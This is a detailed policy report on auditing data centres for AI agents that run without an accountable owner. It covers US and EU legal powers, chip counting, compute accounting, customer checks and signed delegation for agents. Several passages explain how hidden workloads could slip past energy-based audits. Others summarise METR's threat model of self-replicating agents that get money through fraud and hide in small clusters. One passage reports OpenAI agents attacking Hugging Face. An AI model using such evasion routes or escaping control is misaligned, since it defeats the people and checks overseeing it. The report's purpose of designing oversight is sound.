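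Congress may settle part of this in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. They have also agreed to include the Chip Security Act, which would lead to location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill had not passed by early December 2026. An auditor could not learn from either measure who had asked for a job, though the second could help with counting chips. A plan in Malaysia could also help with counting. According to The Vanguard USA, the country's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

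### Laws and promises aimed at AI developers

Most other American measures concern models and the companies that develop them. Lieu's office describes two bills that address the risk of losing control of an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading AI companies to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Companies can report only the incidents they notice, so reporting would do little to expose an agent they have missed.

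A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create national rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe a revised version that would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. An auditor could hardly assess that without records of which agents ran which experiments, so these audits might open an AI developer's internal cluster to inspection. None of the three bills is law, and any not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

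The states have moved faster. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires independent audits from 2028. AB 1405, a California bill, concerns a state register of AI auditors. These measures could create a supply of qualified auditors and give them a reason to visit AI developers. But they focus on models, safety procedures and auditors, and give no one the right to inspect a cloud company's customer accounts.

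The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor assesses both, and an independent board committee reviews the results.

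According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a process for controls that ensure models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. To check this, a company has to monitor its models while they run, so the Accord could reach some workloads. However, the company designs the controls, and the auditor could approve them without tracing any job to the person who authorised it. The commitments also appear to cover only the signatories' own models, not what their cloud customers run.

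Anthropic and OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in the same month, to admit embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators who work inside a company could examine jobs while they are running and question the staff responsible, which is difficult for an auditor who visits once a year. But a public pledge gives evaluators no enforceable right to see anything. Contracts will determine details such as which clusters they may examine and whether they can publish a finding that the company dislikes.

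### What an ordinary cloud audit examines

Cloud companies already undergo regular audits, and an operator might offer a recent certificate as evidence that its workloads are legitimate. These audits mostly test *controls*, the procedures and technical safeguards a company uses to prevent or catch problems. For companies that host AI systems, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) calls for independent assessments at least once a year. Under these guidelines, auditors examine policies, check that management oversees them, interview staff and inspect samples of evidence, such as security reports and records of repairs.

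Under one closely related item in the guidelines, the auditor should confirm that the operator can see automated responses to unusual events, such as an anomaly in a customer's use of resources. An operator could pass by showing that its alerts work, without anyone establishing who caused a particular anomaly.

Sampling suits this purpose because a faulty control tends to fail repeatedly. If a required approval is missing from 5 per cent of jobs, a random sample of 60 jobs has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Stray agents may be much rarer. If the example facility runs 60,000 workloads in a month and ten of them belong to a stray agent, a sample of the same size has only about a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. If it did, the auditor would still have to recognise that something was wrong.

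A cloud audit is still useful beforehand because it can reveal poor access controls, which may make the operator's job log unreliable. The auditor should know that before using the log to trace anything.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over AI models than any American regulator has. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind most chatbots. It can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate serious risks across the EU, it can evaluate the model and request access to it, including the source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent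 of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to the company that provides the model. A data centre's customer is subject to them only if it is a model provider, and renting accelerators does not make it a provider. The Commission therefore could not use these powers to demand the example facility's records on all 400 customers. The powers would also not ordinarily cover a firm that only runs someone else's model, even if an unapproved agent was using that model in the firm's account.

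The Act also limits what the Commission can learn about providers, because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. During that period, a developer's newest models may be running only on its own cluster. Ansari also points out that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

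The EU's cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, is a more promising basis for inspecting a building. It covers data centre and cloud companies directly, and national authorities can subject the more important ones to on-site inspections, random checks and security audits without first suspecting a violation. An inspector could reasonably ask how the operator would detect an agent using a stolen account, because such use is a security breach. But the directive concerns cybersecurity, and an agent that an employee started against company policy might not breach the data centre's security.

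### Can a regulator demand the whole job log?

Suppose a regulator asks the example facility for its complete job log for one month. The log gives the account, start and finish times, machines and number of accelerators for every job, including the operator's own. It contains no customer code or data. The regulator wants to check that every workload has an owner, and suspects no one of wrongdoing.

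If the facility is in the United States, the regulator first needs a statute that authorises the demand, and none of the American measures above does. The FTC or a prosecutor could seek parts of the log for an investigation, but not for a general audit of AI workloads.

Congress could authorise data centre inspections by statute, but the statute would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The closest precedent is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), about a city ordinance that required hotel owners to show police their guest registers on demand or face possible jail time. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty.

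The ruling left the duty to keep a register in place and did not require the police to suspect a guest or hotel. They could use an administrative subpoena, an agency's written order for records, as long as the hotel could challenge it before being punished. A job log is like a guest register, since both are a business's own records of who used its facilities and when. A statute that gave the operator a chance to object therefore probably would not need to require suspicion either.

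The Court allows inspections without this safeguard in closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it listed only liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities and states had long licensed them. Data centres would have difficulty qualifying as closely regulated under present rules.

A subpoena also has to be reasonable in scope. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court accepted that an agency may investigate just to confirm that nobody is breaking the law, but required the demand to be relevant and reasonably definite. A request for specified fields covering one month should be easier to enforce than an open-ended demand for all records. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) indicates that the regulator would usually need a warrant to enter the building. It could get one without specific suspicion by showing that it had chosen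 the facility under a neutral inspection plan.

Customers have a weaker constitutional objection because the log belongs to the operator. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of his account. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for mobile phone records that reveal a person's movements over time. A customer might argue that detailed job records deserve the same protection, but a company's use of accelerators reveals much less about anyone's private life.

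The bigger obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects customers of companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. Renting out accelerators fits that description well. The legal process the government needs depends on the information it wants.

| Information | What the government ordinarily needs |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and means of payment | Subpoena |
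| Session times, length of service and assigned network addresses | Subpoena |
| Detailed usage records, probably including accelerators per job | Court order or warrant |
| Customer's stored code, data and messages | Warrant, in usual practice |
| Operator's own internal jobs | No special process under this Act, because there is no customer |

The court order requirement in the third row would prevent the regulator from getting the full log. The order requires specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation, and a regulator with no suspicion cannot meet that test. Congress could write an exception into its new statute, but a state legislature could not override the federal Act.

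The Act lets an operator give a private party records other than the contents of communications, so an auditor under contract could receive the entire log if the operator's promises to its customers permit it. The operator could not ordinarily volunteer the same customer records to a government agency. A regulator could not avoid these limits simply by sending a private firm to collect the log, because courts can treat a private party acting on the government's behalf as part of the government.

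Some exceptions would help once an audit had found something. An operator may give customer records to the government with the customer's consent, in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or where necessary to protect the operator's own rights or property. The last exception could apply if an operator found an agent that had broken into its machines. While the government seeks a court order, it can also require the operator to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can extend this period once.

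In the EU, the regulator would again need a law authorising the demand and would have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR protects people rather than companies, but the log would probably contain personal data, such as the usernames of customers' staff. The recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, state that authorities' requests for data should be reasoned and occasional, and should not cover an entire filing system. A demand for the entire job log conflicts with that guidance.

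A regulator's request for a month's log of all workloads might be lawful even if it covers owners who are not under suspicion. In a 2022 case, *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests*, the Latvian tax authority wanted a website to provide details of its car advertisements every month. The EU's Court of Justice did not forbid this kind of bulk request, but it required the authority to show that the data were necessary for a specific purpose and that collection would last no longer than strictly necessary. A regulator could argue that it cannot find a workload without an owner by looking only at workloads whose owners are already under suspicion, but it would have more trouble explaining why it needed every owner's name from the outset.

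The EU's Digital Services Act also limits what a regulator could make the operator do. It prohibits a general obligation on hosting companies, including cloud companies, to monitor the information they store or to look actively for illegal activity. A duty to search all customers' files for unapproved agents would be hard to reconcile with that, but a duty to record which account rented which machine should be easier to defend, because the operator can do it without looking at what the customer stores.

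EU law also limits keeping records in bulk. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies retain data about practically everyone's communications. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it accepted general retention of traffic and location data only for a limited period and in response to a serious threat to national security. A law that made data centre operators store every customer's detailed activity for years would invite a similar challenge, although these cases do not apply directly to job logs, which an operator may already keep for billing.

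A US or EU regulator would do better to demand usage records in two stages. It could first ask for one month's log with codes in place of customers' names, check whether every job matches an account, and add up the accelerator time. It would then request identities only for the jobs that did not fit, giving the operator a chance to object each time. In the United States, the first stage would still need authority from Congress, because detailed usage records may still be protected without names. But a two-stage demand would be easier to defend as reasonable, and in the EU it would fit the GDPR's requirement to use no more personal data than necessary.

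## Counting the chips and accounting for their time

A job log tells an auditor little unless the auditor knows how many machines it ought to cover. An operator could hand over a flawless record for 1,240 servers while ten more worked in the next room. The auditor therefore starts with the hardware and proceeds in five steps:

1. List every accelerator in the building, with its serial number and location.
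2. Check the list against the machines themselves.
3. Measure how much work the accelerators did over a set period.
4. Add up how much of that work the declared workloads explain.
5. Investigate whatever is left over.

The last three steps make up compute accounting. An auditor could instead account for other things AI needs, such as electricity, training data or algorithms, but Baker and colleagues prefer chips because they are both specialised and bulky. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

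### Counting the accelerators

The operator's equipment register provides the first list of chips. Invoices and delivery records provide a second, and the auditor can ask suppliers for their copies, which the operator cannot alter.

Inspectors then check the register against the racks to find missing machines, and the racks against the register to find undeclared ones. A missing accelerator also needs an explanation, because it may be running somewhere else.

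A small team could look at all 1,250 servers in the example facility, but opening each one to count the eight accelerator chips inside would interrupt customers' work. Software can instead read the chips' serial numbers from every server, and inspectors can open a random sample to check the results. The count should include storerooms, equipment under repair and any customer-owned machines in the building. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, either of which could supply a machine with power that the meters don't record.

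Machines can be moved after the inspectors leave, so the auditor may also want cameras and seals that show tampering. The other records differ mainly in who could alter them.

| Record | What it shows | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and serial records | Which accelerators the operator received | Operator, but not the supplier's copy |
| Scheduler log, which records how the facility's software allots machines to jobs | Which account had which accelerators, and when | Operator's administrators, or an agent with their access |
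| Bills | How many hours each customer paid for | Operator, though customers have their own copies |
| Readings from the chips' own sensors | How hard each accelerator worked | Whoever controls the machine's software |
| Power meters on the supply to each server | How much electricity the server used | Whoever maintains the meters; hardly anyone if the auditor installs and seals them |

An agent that had taken over an administrator's account might be able to delete its jobs from the scheduler log, but it could not change a supplier's invoice or a sealed meter. Customer bills don't cover the operator's own jobs, and a large customer may not notice a few extra hours. Ansari also points out that each cloud company's records cover only its own machines.

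### A month's accounts

The auditor assigns each of the example facility's 7.2 million monthly accelerator-hours to a category. The scheduler log shows how the hours should have been used, and the auditor checks this against the meters. The figures below are invented.

| Use of accelerator time | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Switched off or under repair | 180,000 |
| Switched on, with no job assigned | 620,000 |
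| Reserved by customers but unused | 400,000 |
| Customers' completed jobs | 4,500,000 |
| Customers' failed or cancelled jobs | 250,000 |
| Operator's own jobs | 1,130,000 |
| Unexplained | 120,000 |
| **Total** | **7,200,000** |

Auditors need to check chips logged as idle because they are an obvious place to run an undeclared workload. An accelerator with no job should draw little power, but the amount varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 63 and 96 watts on an Nvidia A100 with no declared work running. The highest reading came just after a heavy job, before the chip had settled. A chip that draws several hundred watts for a week while the log shows it as free is plainly doing work that the log omits.

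Failed jobs are harder to check because they may leave no finished result. The auditor can accept the logged hours up to the failure if error messages or partial output support them. If a customer's jobs fail unusually often, the auditor should ask why, though software bugs are the most likely cause.

The 120,000 unexplained hours equal 167 accelerators running all month. They could come from a missing log entry, a repair team's test, an undeclared workload or errors in the auditor's own estimates.

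### Checking that a job needed its time

A scheduler log shows how long a customer held an accelerator, which may be longer than the declared work required. A customer who declares a training run and holds the machines for twice as long as the run needed could have used the extra time for another workload. Baker and colleagues set out three ways to check whether the declared work accounts for the time.

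The first estimates how long the declared work should have taken:

accelerator-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. It ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have matched the two. Training commonly reaches about 50 per cent.

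Suppose a customer of the example facility declares a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations on chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. The run needs 1 million accelerator-hours at 50 per cent utilisation and 1.25 million at 40 per cent. The difference equals 347 accelerators working all month.

The auditor would normally assume high utilisation, so that a customer cannot pass off a fast job as a slow one and use the time saved for something else. But this penalises honest customers with inefficient software. In the example, a customer who achieved only 40 per cent would have 250,000 hours that the auditor could not explain. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the utilisation that similar jobs have achieved, and offering technical help to operators who fall short of it.

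Their second method estimates the operations the chips performed from the electricity they used. For each short interval, the auditor multiplies the energy used by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy, then adds up the results. This ratio of operations to energy is hard to know because it depends on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and temperature, and how often it fetches data from memory. Baker and colleagues mention that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

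Duplicated operations complicate this method. During training, a chip often repeats a calculation to avoid storing the first result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run with 10²⁵ declared operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor who didn't know about the repetition would see 50% more work than the customer had declared. Baker and colleagues propose limiting how much repetition a customer may claim. Inference normally involves none, so its totals are easier to compare.

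Their third method records the power-use pattern a declared workload should produce and counts only the hours when power use matches it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a closely related method on a single chip.

None of these methods deals easily with work that isn't AI, such as climate simulations, which also run on accelerators. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move such work to other kinds of chip. Otherwise the auditor could examine its code, look at how it moves data or develop a separate check for it. If the work is not sensitive, the customer could let the auditor see it.

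### How large a hidden workload the totals can reveal

Suppose the auditor's estimate of total work could be wrong by up to 2 per cent in either direction. In the example facility, that is 144,000 accelerator-hours, or 200 accelerators running continuously. The 120,000 unexplained hours in the invented accounts are within this margin, so the total alone gives the auditor no reason to suspect a hidden workload.

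A workload slightly above the margin could also go undetected. If the estimate were 2 per cent too low, hidden work on 300 accelerators would look like work on 100. The auditor could be sure of detecting a month-long workload only if it used more than 400 accelerators. A single server's 5,760 hours would fall within the margin of error.

The 2 per cent figure is an assumption. No published study has measured the error for a whole facility, though several have measured parts of it. The best power meters are much more accurate than 2 per cent. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a meter on a server with four H100s that was accurate to 0.07 per cent plus 0.04 per cent of its measuring range.

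The sensors inside the chips are worse. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared readings from Nvidia's built-in power sensors with those from an external meter and found errors of about 5 per cent either way. On A100s and H100s, the sensor sampled power during only a quarter of the running time, so it could miss large changes during the rest.

Even a perfect electricity meter does not measure computation, which is what the auditor wants to know about. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much computation a deceptive operator could hide within a given energy total. They found that the energy needed for one operation in a common number format varied by a factor of two, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved. The same energy total can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

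They expressed the limit as a share of the work the machine could do in the declared number format. Their worst-case bound was 1.16, so the energy total ruled out almost nothing. The bound can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some number formats than in others. It may be too pessimistic, but in an experiment they hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

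With extra restrictions, the bound fell to 0.059. The auditor would have to know the chip's clock speed and re-run the declared work on separate machines. They would also have to assume that the hidden work resembled one of two language-model calculations the researchers had measured, and that the chip never dropped to its lowest idle power. Auditors cannot yet observe the clock speed reliably, and without it the bound stays near 1 even if they re-run the work.

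The table converts these figures to the example facility. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s and did not calculate a limit for a whole facility, so the last two rows give only a rough idea of scale.

| Quantity | Share of total | Equivalent in accelerators running all month |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 0.08% | 8 |
| Error of a laboratory power meter at full range | 0.11% | 11 |
| Assumed error | 2% | 200 |
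| Error of built-in power sensors | 5% | 500 |
| Hidden work that energy totals could miss, with every restriction | 5.9% | 590 |
| Hidden work in the experiment | 41% | 4,100 |

An operator looking for a stray agent has no reason to disguise its own jobs, so the last two rows are probably too pessimistic for that case. But 2 per cent looks optimistic for an audit of an operator that might cheat.

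A secure counter inside each chip would remove the need to infer operations from electricity use. H100s already count their operations, but Ansari notes that software can access these counters and that Nvidia designed them to find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use.

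The auditor can get more from existing records by checking them over shorter periods. A hidden job on 2,000 accelerators for three days uses 144,000 accelerator-hours, which is 2 per cent of the month's total but 20 per cent of the total for those three days.

Comparing the records machine by machine helps even more. A 2 per cent error on one server is only about 115 accelerator-hours a month. If the log shows that server as idle when it ran all month, the discrepancy is 5,760 hours. The auditor could hardly miss that, though it would be too small to notice in the facility's total.

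This works only when the hidden workload uses time that the log shows as free. If the work is spread thinly across many busy servers, the discrepancy on each will be within the margin of error. If an agent runs on a server that a customer has legitimately rented, there may be no discrepancy, because the hours belong to the customer's account. Accounting can find a large undeclared job or an undeclared machine at work, but it is a poor way to find a small agent inside an authorised account.

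### Machines outside the audit

The accounts also don't cover machines in other buildings. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines the risk from such machines by analysing AI agents that copy themselves and acquire money and hardware without human control. It finds no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale. They might earn money through fraud, then either use shell companies to get past identity checks or buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops.

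The agents might then spread across many small, hidden clusters. After talking to experts, METR concluded that agents could probably hide most of these clusters from the authorities if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. METR was judging what capable agents could do and had not found such a network.

One reply is that governments can restrict the purchase and rental of accelerators even if they cannot find every machine. Large orders are easy to notice, and sellers can refuse buyers they cannot identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes a version of this argument about international agreements. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

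That would make it hard for agents to acquire tens of thousands of new accelerators, but it would do much less to stop them renting one server. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming GPUs out of their analysis and consider only whether controls are technically feasible, setting aside legal and commercial obstacles. The reply is convincing about how large a hidden population of agents could grow, but it doesn't show that anyone could eliminate a small one.

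Researchers know the location of only some of the advanced AI chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The facilities Epoch identified held only 15 per cent of the total, but it was looking for large sites, so a wider search should find more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

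*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite and infrared images, electricity data and customs records as the main ways to look for undeclared sites. Infrared can help because accelerators give off a lot of heat. These methods work best on large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which is about the size of the example facility. A satellite search might miss anything smaller, and a single server in an office would use less than a thousandth as much power.

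*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers undersea sites large enough for training runs on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. It concludes that satellites could probably track their construction, but that finished sites would be much harder to find. Underground sites might be easier to detect once built, but their builders could disguise the construction as mining.

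Informants can reveal what satellites miss, but a small site has fewer employees who might report it. A site run by AI agents might have no employees at all, though someone would probably still have sold the agents the hardware or the electricity.

An auditor of one facility can help with this search by reporting accelerators that a supplier delivered to the operator but that inspectors could not find. Investigators could then look for those chips by serial number, and any location software on them might show where they had gone.

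## Tracing each workload to an accountable customer

Once the auditor knows which accelerators are in the building and how long each one worked, they need to find out who was responsible for the work. They pick a job and follow the records from the server back to a person.

Suppose all eight accelerators in one of the example facility's servers ran from Friday evening to Sunday night. The scheduler log has a matching entry with a customer's account number. The account belongs to a small drug-research firm, which pays by bank transfer and appears in the national company register. Login records show that the job started with an access key (a long password that programs use), which an employee created 14 months ago. The auditor calls the firm and learns that six people and an automated testing program use the key, and that none of the six remembers starting the job.

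The operator's records are accurate, but they identify a firm rather than a person. Each link in such a trace needs separate evidence and can fail in a different way.

| Link | Evidence | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Server to scheduler entry | Serial number, start and finish times, meter readings | The log has no entry, or someone has changed it |
| Scheduler entry to account | Account number | Several teams use one account |
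| Account to credential | Login records for the password, key or token that started the job | People and programs share the credential, or a thief has it |
| Account to payer | Contract, invoices, bank or card details | A reseller pays for customers whom the operator has never met |
| Payer to person | Company registers, identity documents, direct contact | The person has left, or is a front for someone else |

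Credentials are especially unreliable for tracing a workload to a person when an agent uses them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes three situations in which an organisation can identify the agent that acted but not the person responsible. The agent may use a shared account, as in the drug firm. It may serve several people without anyone recording whose task it was doing. Or the organisation's identity system may not link agents to owners. According to the paper, established standards can already close these gaps, so a firm that cannot name an agent's owner mainly has a record-keeping problem. The data centre's operator cannot fix that from outside, but it could make better records a condition of the rental contract.

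### Know-your-customer checks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out computing power adopt a version of banks' *know-your-customer* checks, which cover a customer's identity, owners and activity. Under their scheme, an operator might collect:

- the customer's registered name, proof of incorporation, directors and tax number;
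- the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and *beneficial owners*, the people who have substantial control of the company or at least a quarter of its ownership;
- a broad description of what the customer wants the computing power for, and details of anyone to whom it will rent the machines in turn.

The operator would check the answers against government registers and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. It would also monitor usage. If a customer had said it would run a finished model but its usage began to look like training, the operator would reassess the customer.

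These checks would apply only to very large customers. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Because operators bill by the chip-hour, they could keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. They would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

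Later proposals still focused on the amount of computing power. Heim and colleagues added that operators could commission intelligence reports on riskier customers, as banks sometimes do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have operators log all usage under verified identities and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. The Commerce Department's unfinished proposal covers only foreign customers.

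A high threshold exempts almost any stray agent. If each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, one of the example facility's servers would take about 400 years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Egan and Heim considered AI systems that acquire computing power for themselves, and wrote in a footnote that operators should make sure that anyone using their machines is a legitimate legal entity. But under their threshold, nobody would check a system that stayed small. They also mention a tiered scheme with light checks for everyone and full checks for the largest customers. An audit for unsanctioned AI needs at least the light checks for all 400 customers.

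The customer's stated purpose is the hardest item to verify without access to its code and data. Egan and Heim suggest comparing the stated purpose with the type of cluster the customer orders and the hours it uses. This might expose a training run that the customer described as something else, but it would reveal little about a small agent. Ansari considers know-your-customer checks achievable without new research, and technically simple within one company. The difficulty is coordinating them between companies and countries.

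### How well the checks work in banking

Banking shows that this kind of checking can become expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company, that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. Those totals cover much more than identity checks. Egan and Heim do not estimate how much crime the spending prevented, so the figures are not enough to judge whether it was worthwhile.

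The history of bank reporting rules in the US is not very encouraging. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but customers also tried harder to avoid it, some by splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, have also made it hard for the US Treasury to find out who is behind illicit payments. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule requiring US companies to report their beneficial owners from January 2024 would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

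Egan and Heim expect checks on computing to cost much less, because so few customers would reach their threshold. An audit that covers every customer would lose some of that saving, although 400 business accounts are still far fewer than a large bank has. An operator's records are also less informative than a bank's, because the operator usually sees only how many hours a customer used, while a bank can see where a customer's money goes. Identity checks at a data centre are therefore probably more useful for finding the responsible company after something goes wrong than for spotting the problem.

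### Identifiers and signed permissions for agents

Know-your-customer checks identify only the customer. If the customer is a firm with hundreds of agents, the auditor still has to find out which agent started the job and who allowed it to.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out a principle of "traceable identity" for this purpose. Each agent would have a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that cover only specified permissions, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred to another agent. Developers would build the systems that issue the credentials, and the firms that deploy agents would manage them.

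An identifier has to distinguish one running copy of an AI from another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents from the same release, which share a version label and a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data, here the model's parameters. Either detail would narrow a search to that release but would not identify which copy acted. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that such confusion could lead the law to attribute one AI's action to another AI's human principal.

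Even a unique identifier shows only which agent acted. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to show who gave it permission. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used protocols for logging in and granting access online. OAuth already lets someone allow a calendar service to read an itinerary from an airline, for example. Their version uses three *tokens*, which are pieces of data that other parties can verify:

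- The user's ID token identifies the person. An identity provider, such as a login service, issues and signs it after the person logs in.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token gives that agent permission to act for that person. The person signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, any limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time or a way to check whether the person has withdrawn permission.

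South and colleagues had online services in mind, but a data centre could use the same approach. It could refuse to start an agent's job without valid tokens, and store those tokens with the scheduler entry. At the drug firm, the testing program would then have its own credential, linked to whoever had authorised it.

South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to reliably limit what an agent may do, and prefer a machine-readable list of the resources it may use. A data centre's list might allow an agent up to 16 accelerators until Friday, and the scheduler could enforce that limit even if the agent misunderstood its task.

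The signature on a delegation token proves that someone with the person's signing key approved the delegation, but not that they read it. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many approval requests start to grant them without proper review.

Their system is a proposal, but companies have developed related protocols for purchases. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate agents. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol that standardises how agents check out. Such protocols might help show who approved renting a server, but not who approved each job that later ran on it.

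Two research proposals address authority more generally. *Provable Authority* proposes checking agents against the same record of authority that an organisation uses for its human delegates, and issuing a new single-use credential for each approved transaction. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) proposes a "Delegation Grant", an explicit record of who gave authority to whom, which others can verify and the giver can revoke.

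*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that would let people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. A government or another trusted organisation could issue it. The credential could make it harder for an AI system to open an account by itself, and South and colleagues suggest combining it with signed delegation to show that an agent acts for a real person. But an auditor cannot use an anonymous credential to telephone the responsible person, so a data centre would still need a name.

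| Instrument | Who issues it | What it proves | What it leaves unproved | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The agent's developer or the firm that runs it | Which agent acted | Who permitted the action | Firms can use existing identity systems, but agents carry no standard identifier between companies |
| Signed delegation | The person who delegates, with an identity provider confirming who they are | That someone with the person's key gave the agent permission | That the person understood what they permitted | Proposed for agents in general; companies have published related protocols for payments |
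| Personhood credential | A government or another trusted organisation | That a real person obtained it | The person's name, and whether they control the agent | Developers have built some systems that distinguish people from bots online |

### Starting from an agent outside the building

Sometimes an investigation starts when someone sees an agent misbehaving and doesn't know whose it is. This happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations converged.

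Chocron and colleagues propose a faster method for tracing agents that use a model hosted by an AI company. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference number, into something the agent will read. When the agent sends that text to its model, the phrase enters the AI company's logs. The investigator gives the company the phrase and a narrow time window, and the company searches its logs for the account that sent it. In experiments where the agent's owner was not trying to hide, searching for the exact phrase found the right session almost every time.

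The method identifies an account, which someone still has to trace to a person. It also does not work if the agent runs its own copy of a model on machines that its owner controls. It would also fail if the agent ran a downloaded model on rented accelerators, because no AI company would have a log of the agent's requests. The data centre's own records would then be the best place to start.

### Linking one customer's accounts

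An auditor can trace every job to an account and still miss a large project if one customer has spread it over several accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect this for the training of advanced models. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host such training.
- These companies record each workload's size, duration and data traffic.
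- They know who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to one another or to a central body, with codes in place of names if necessary.
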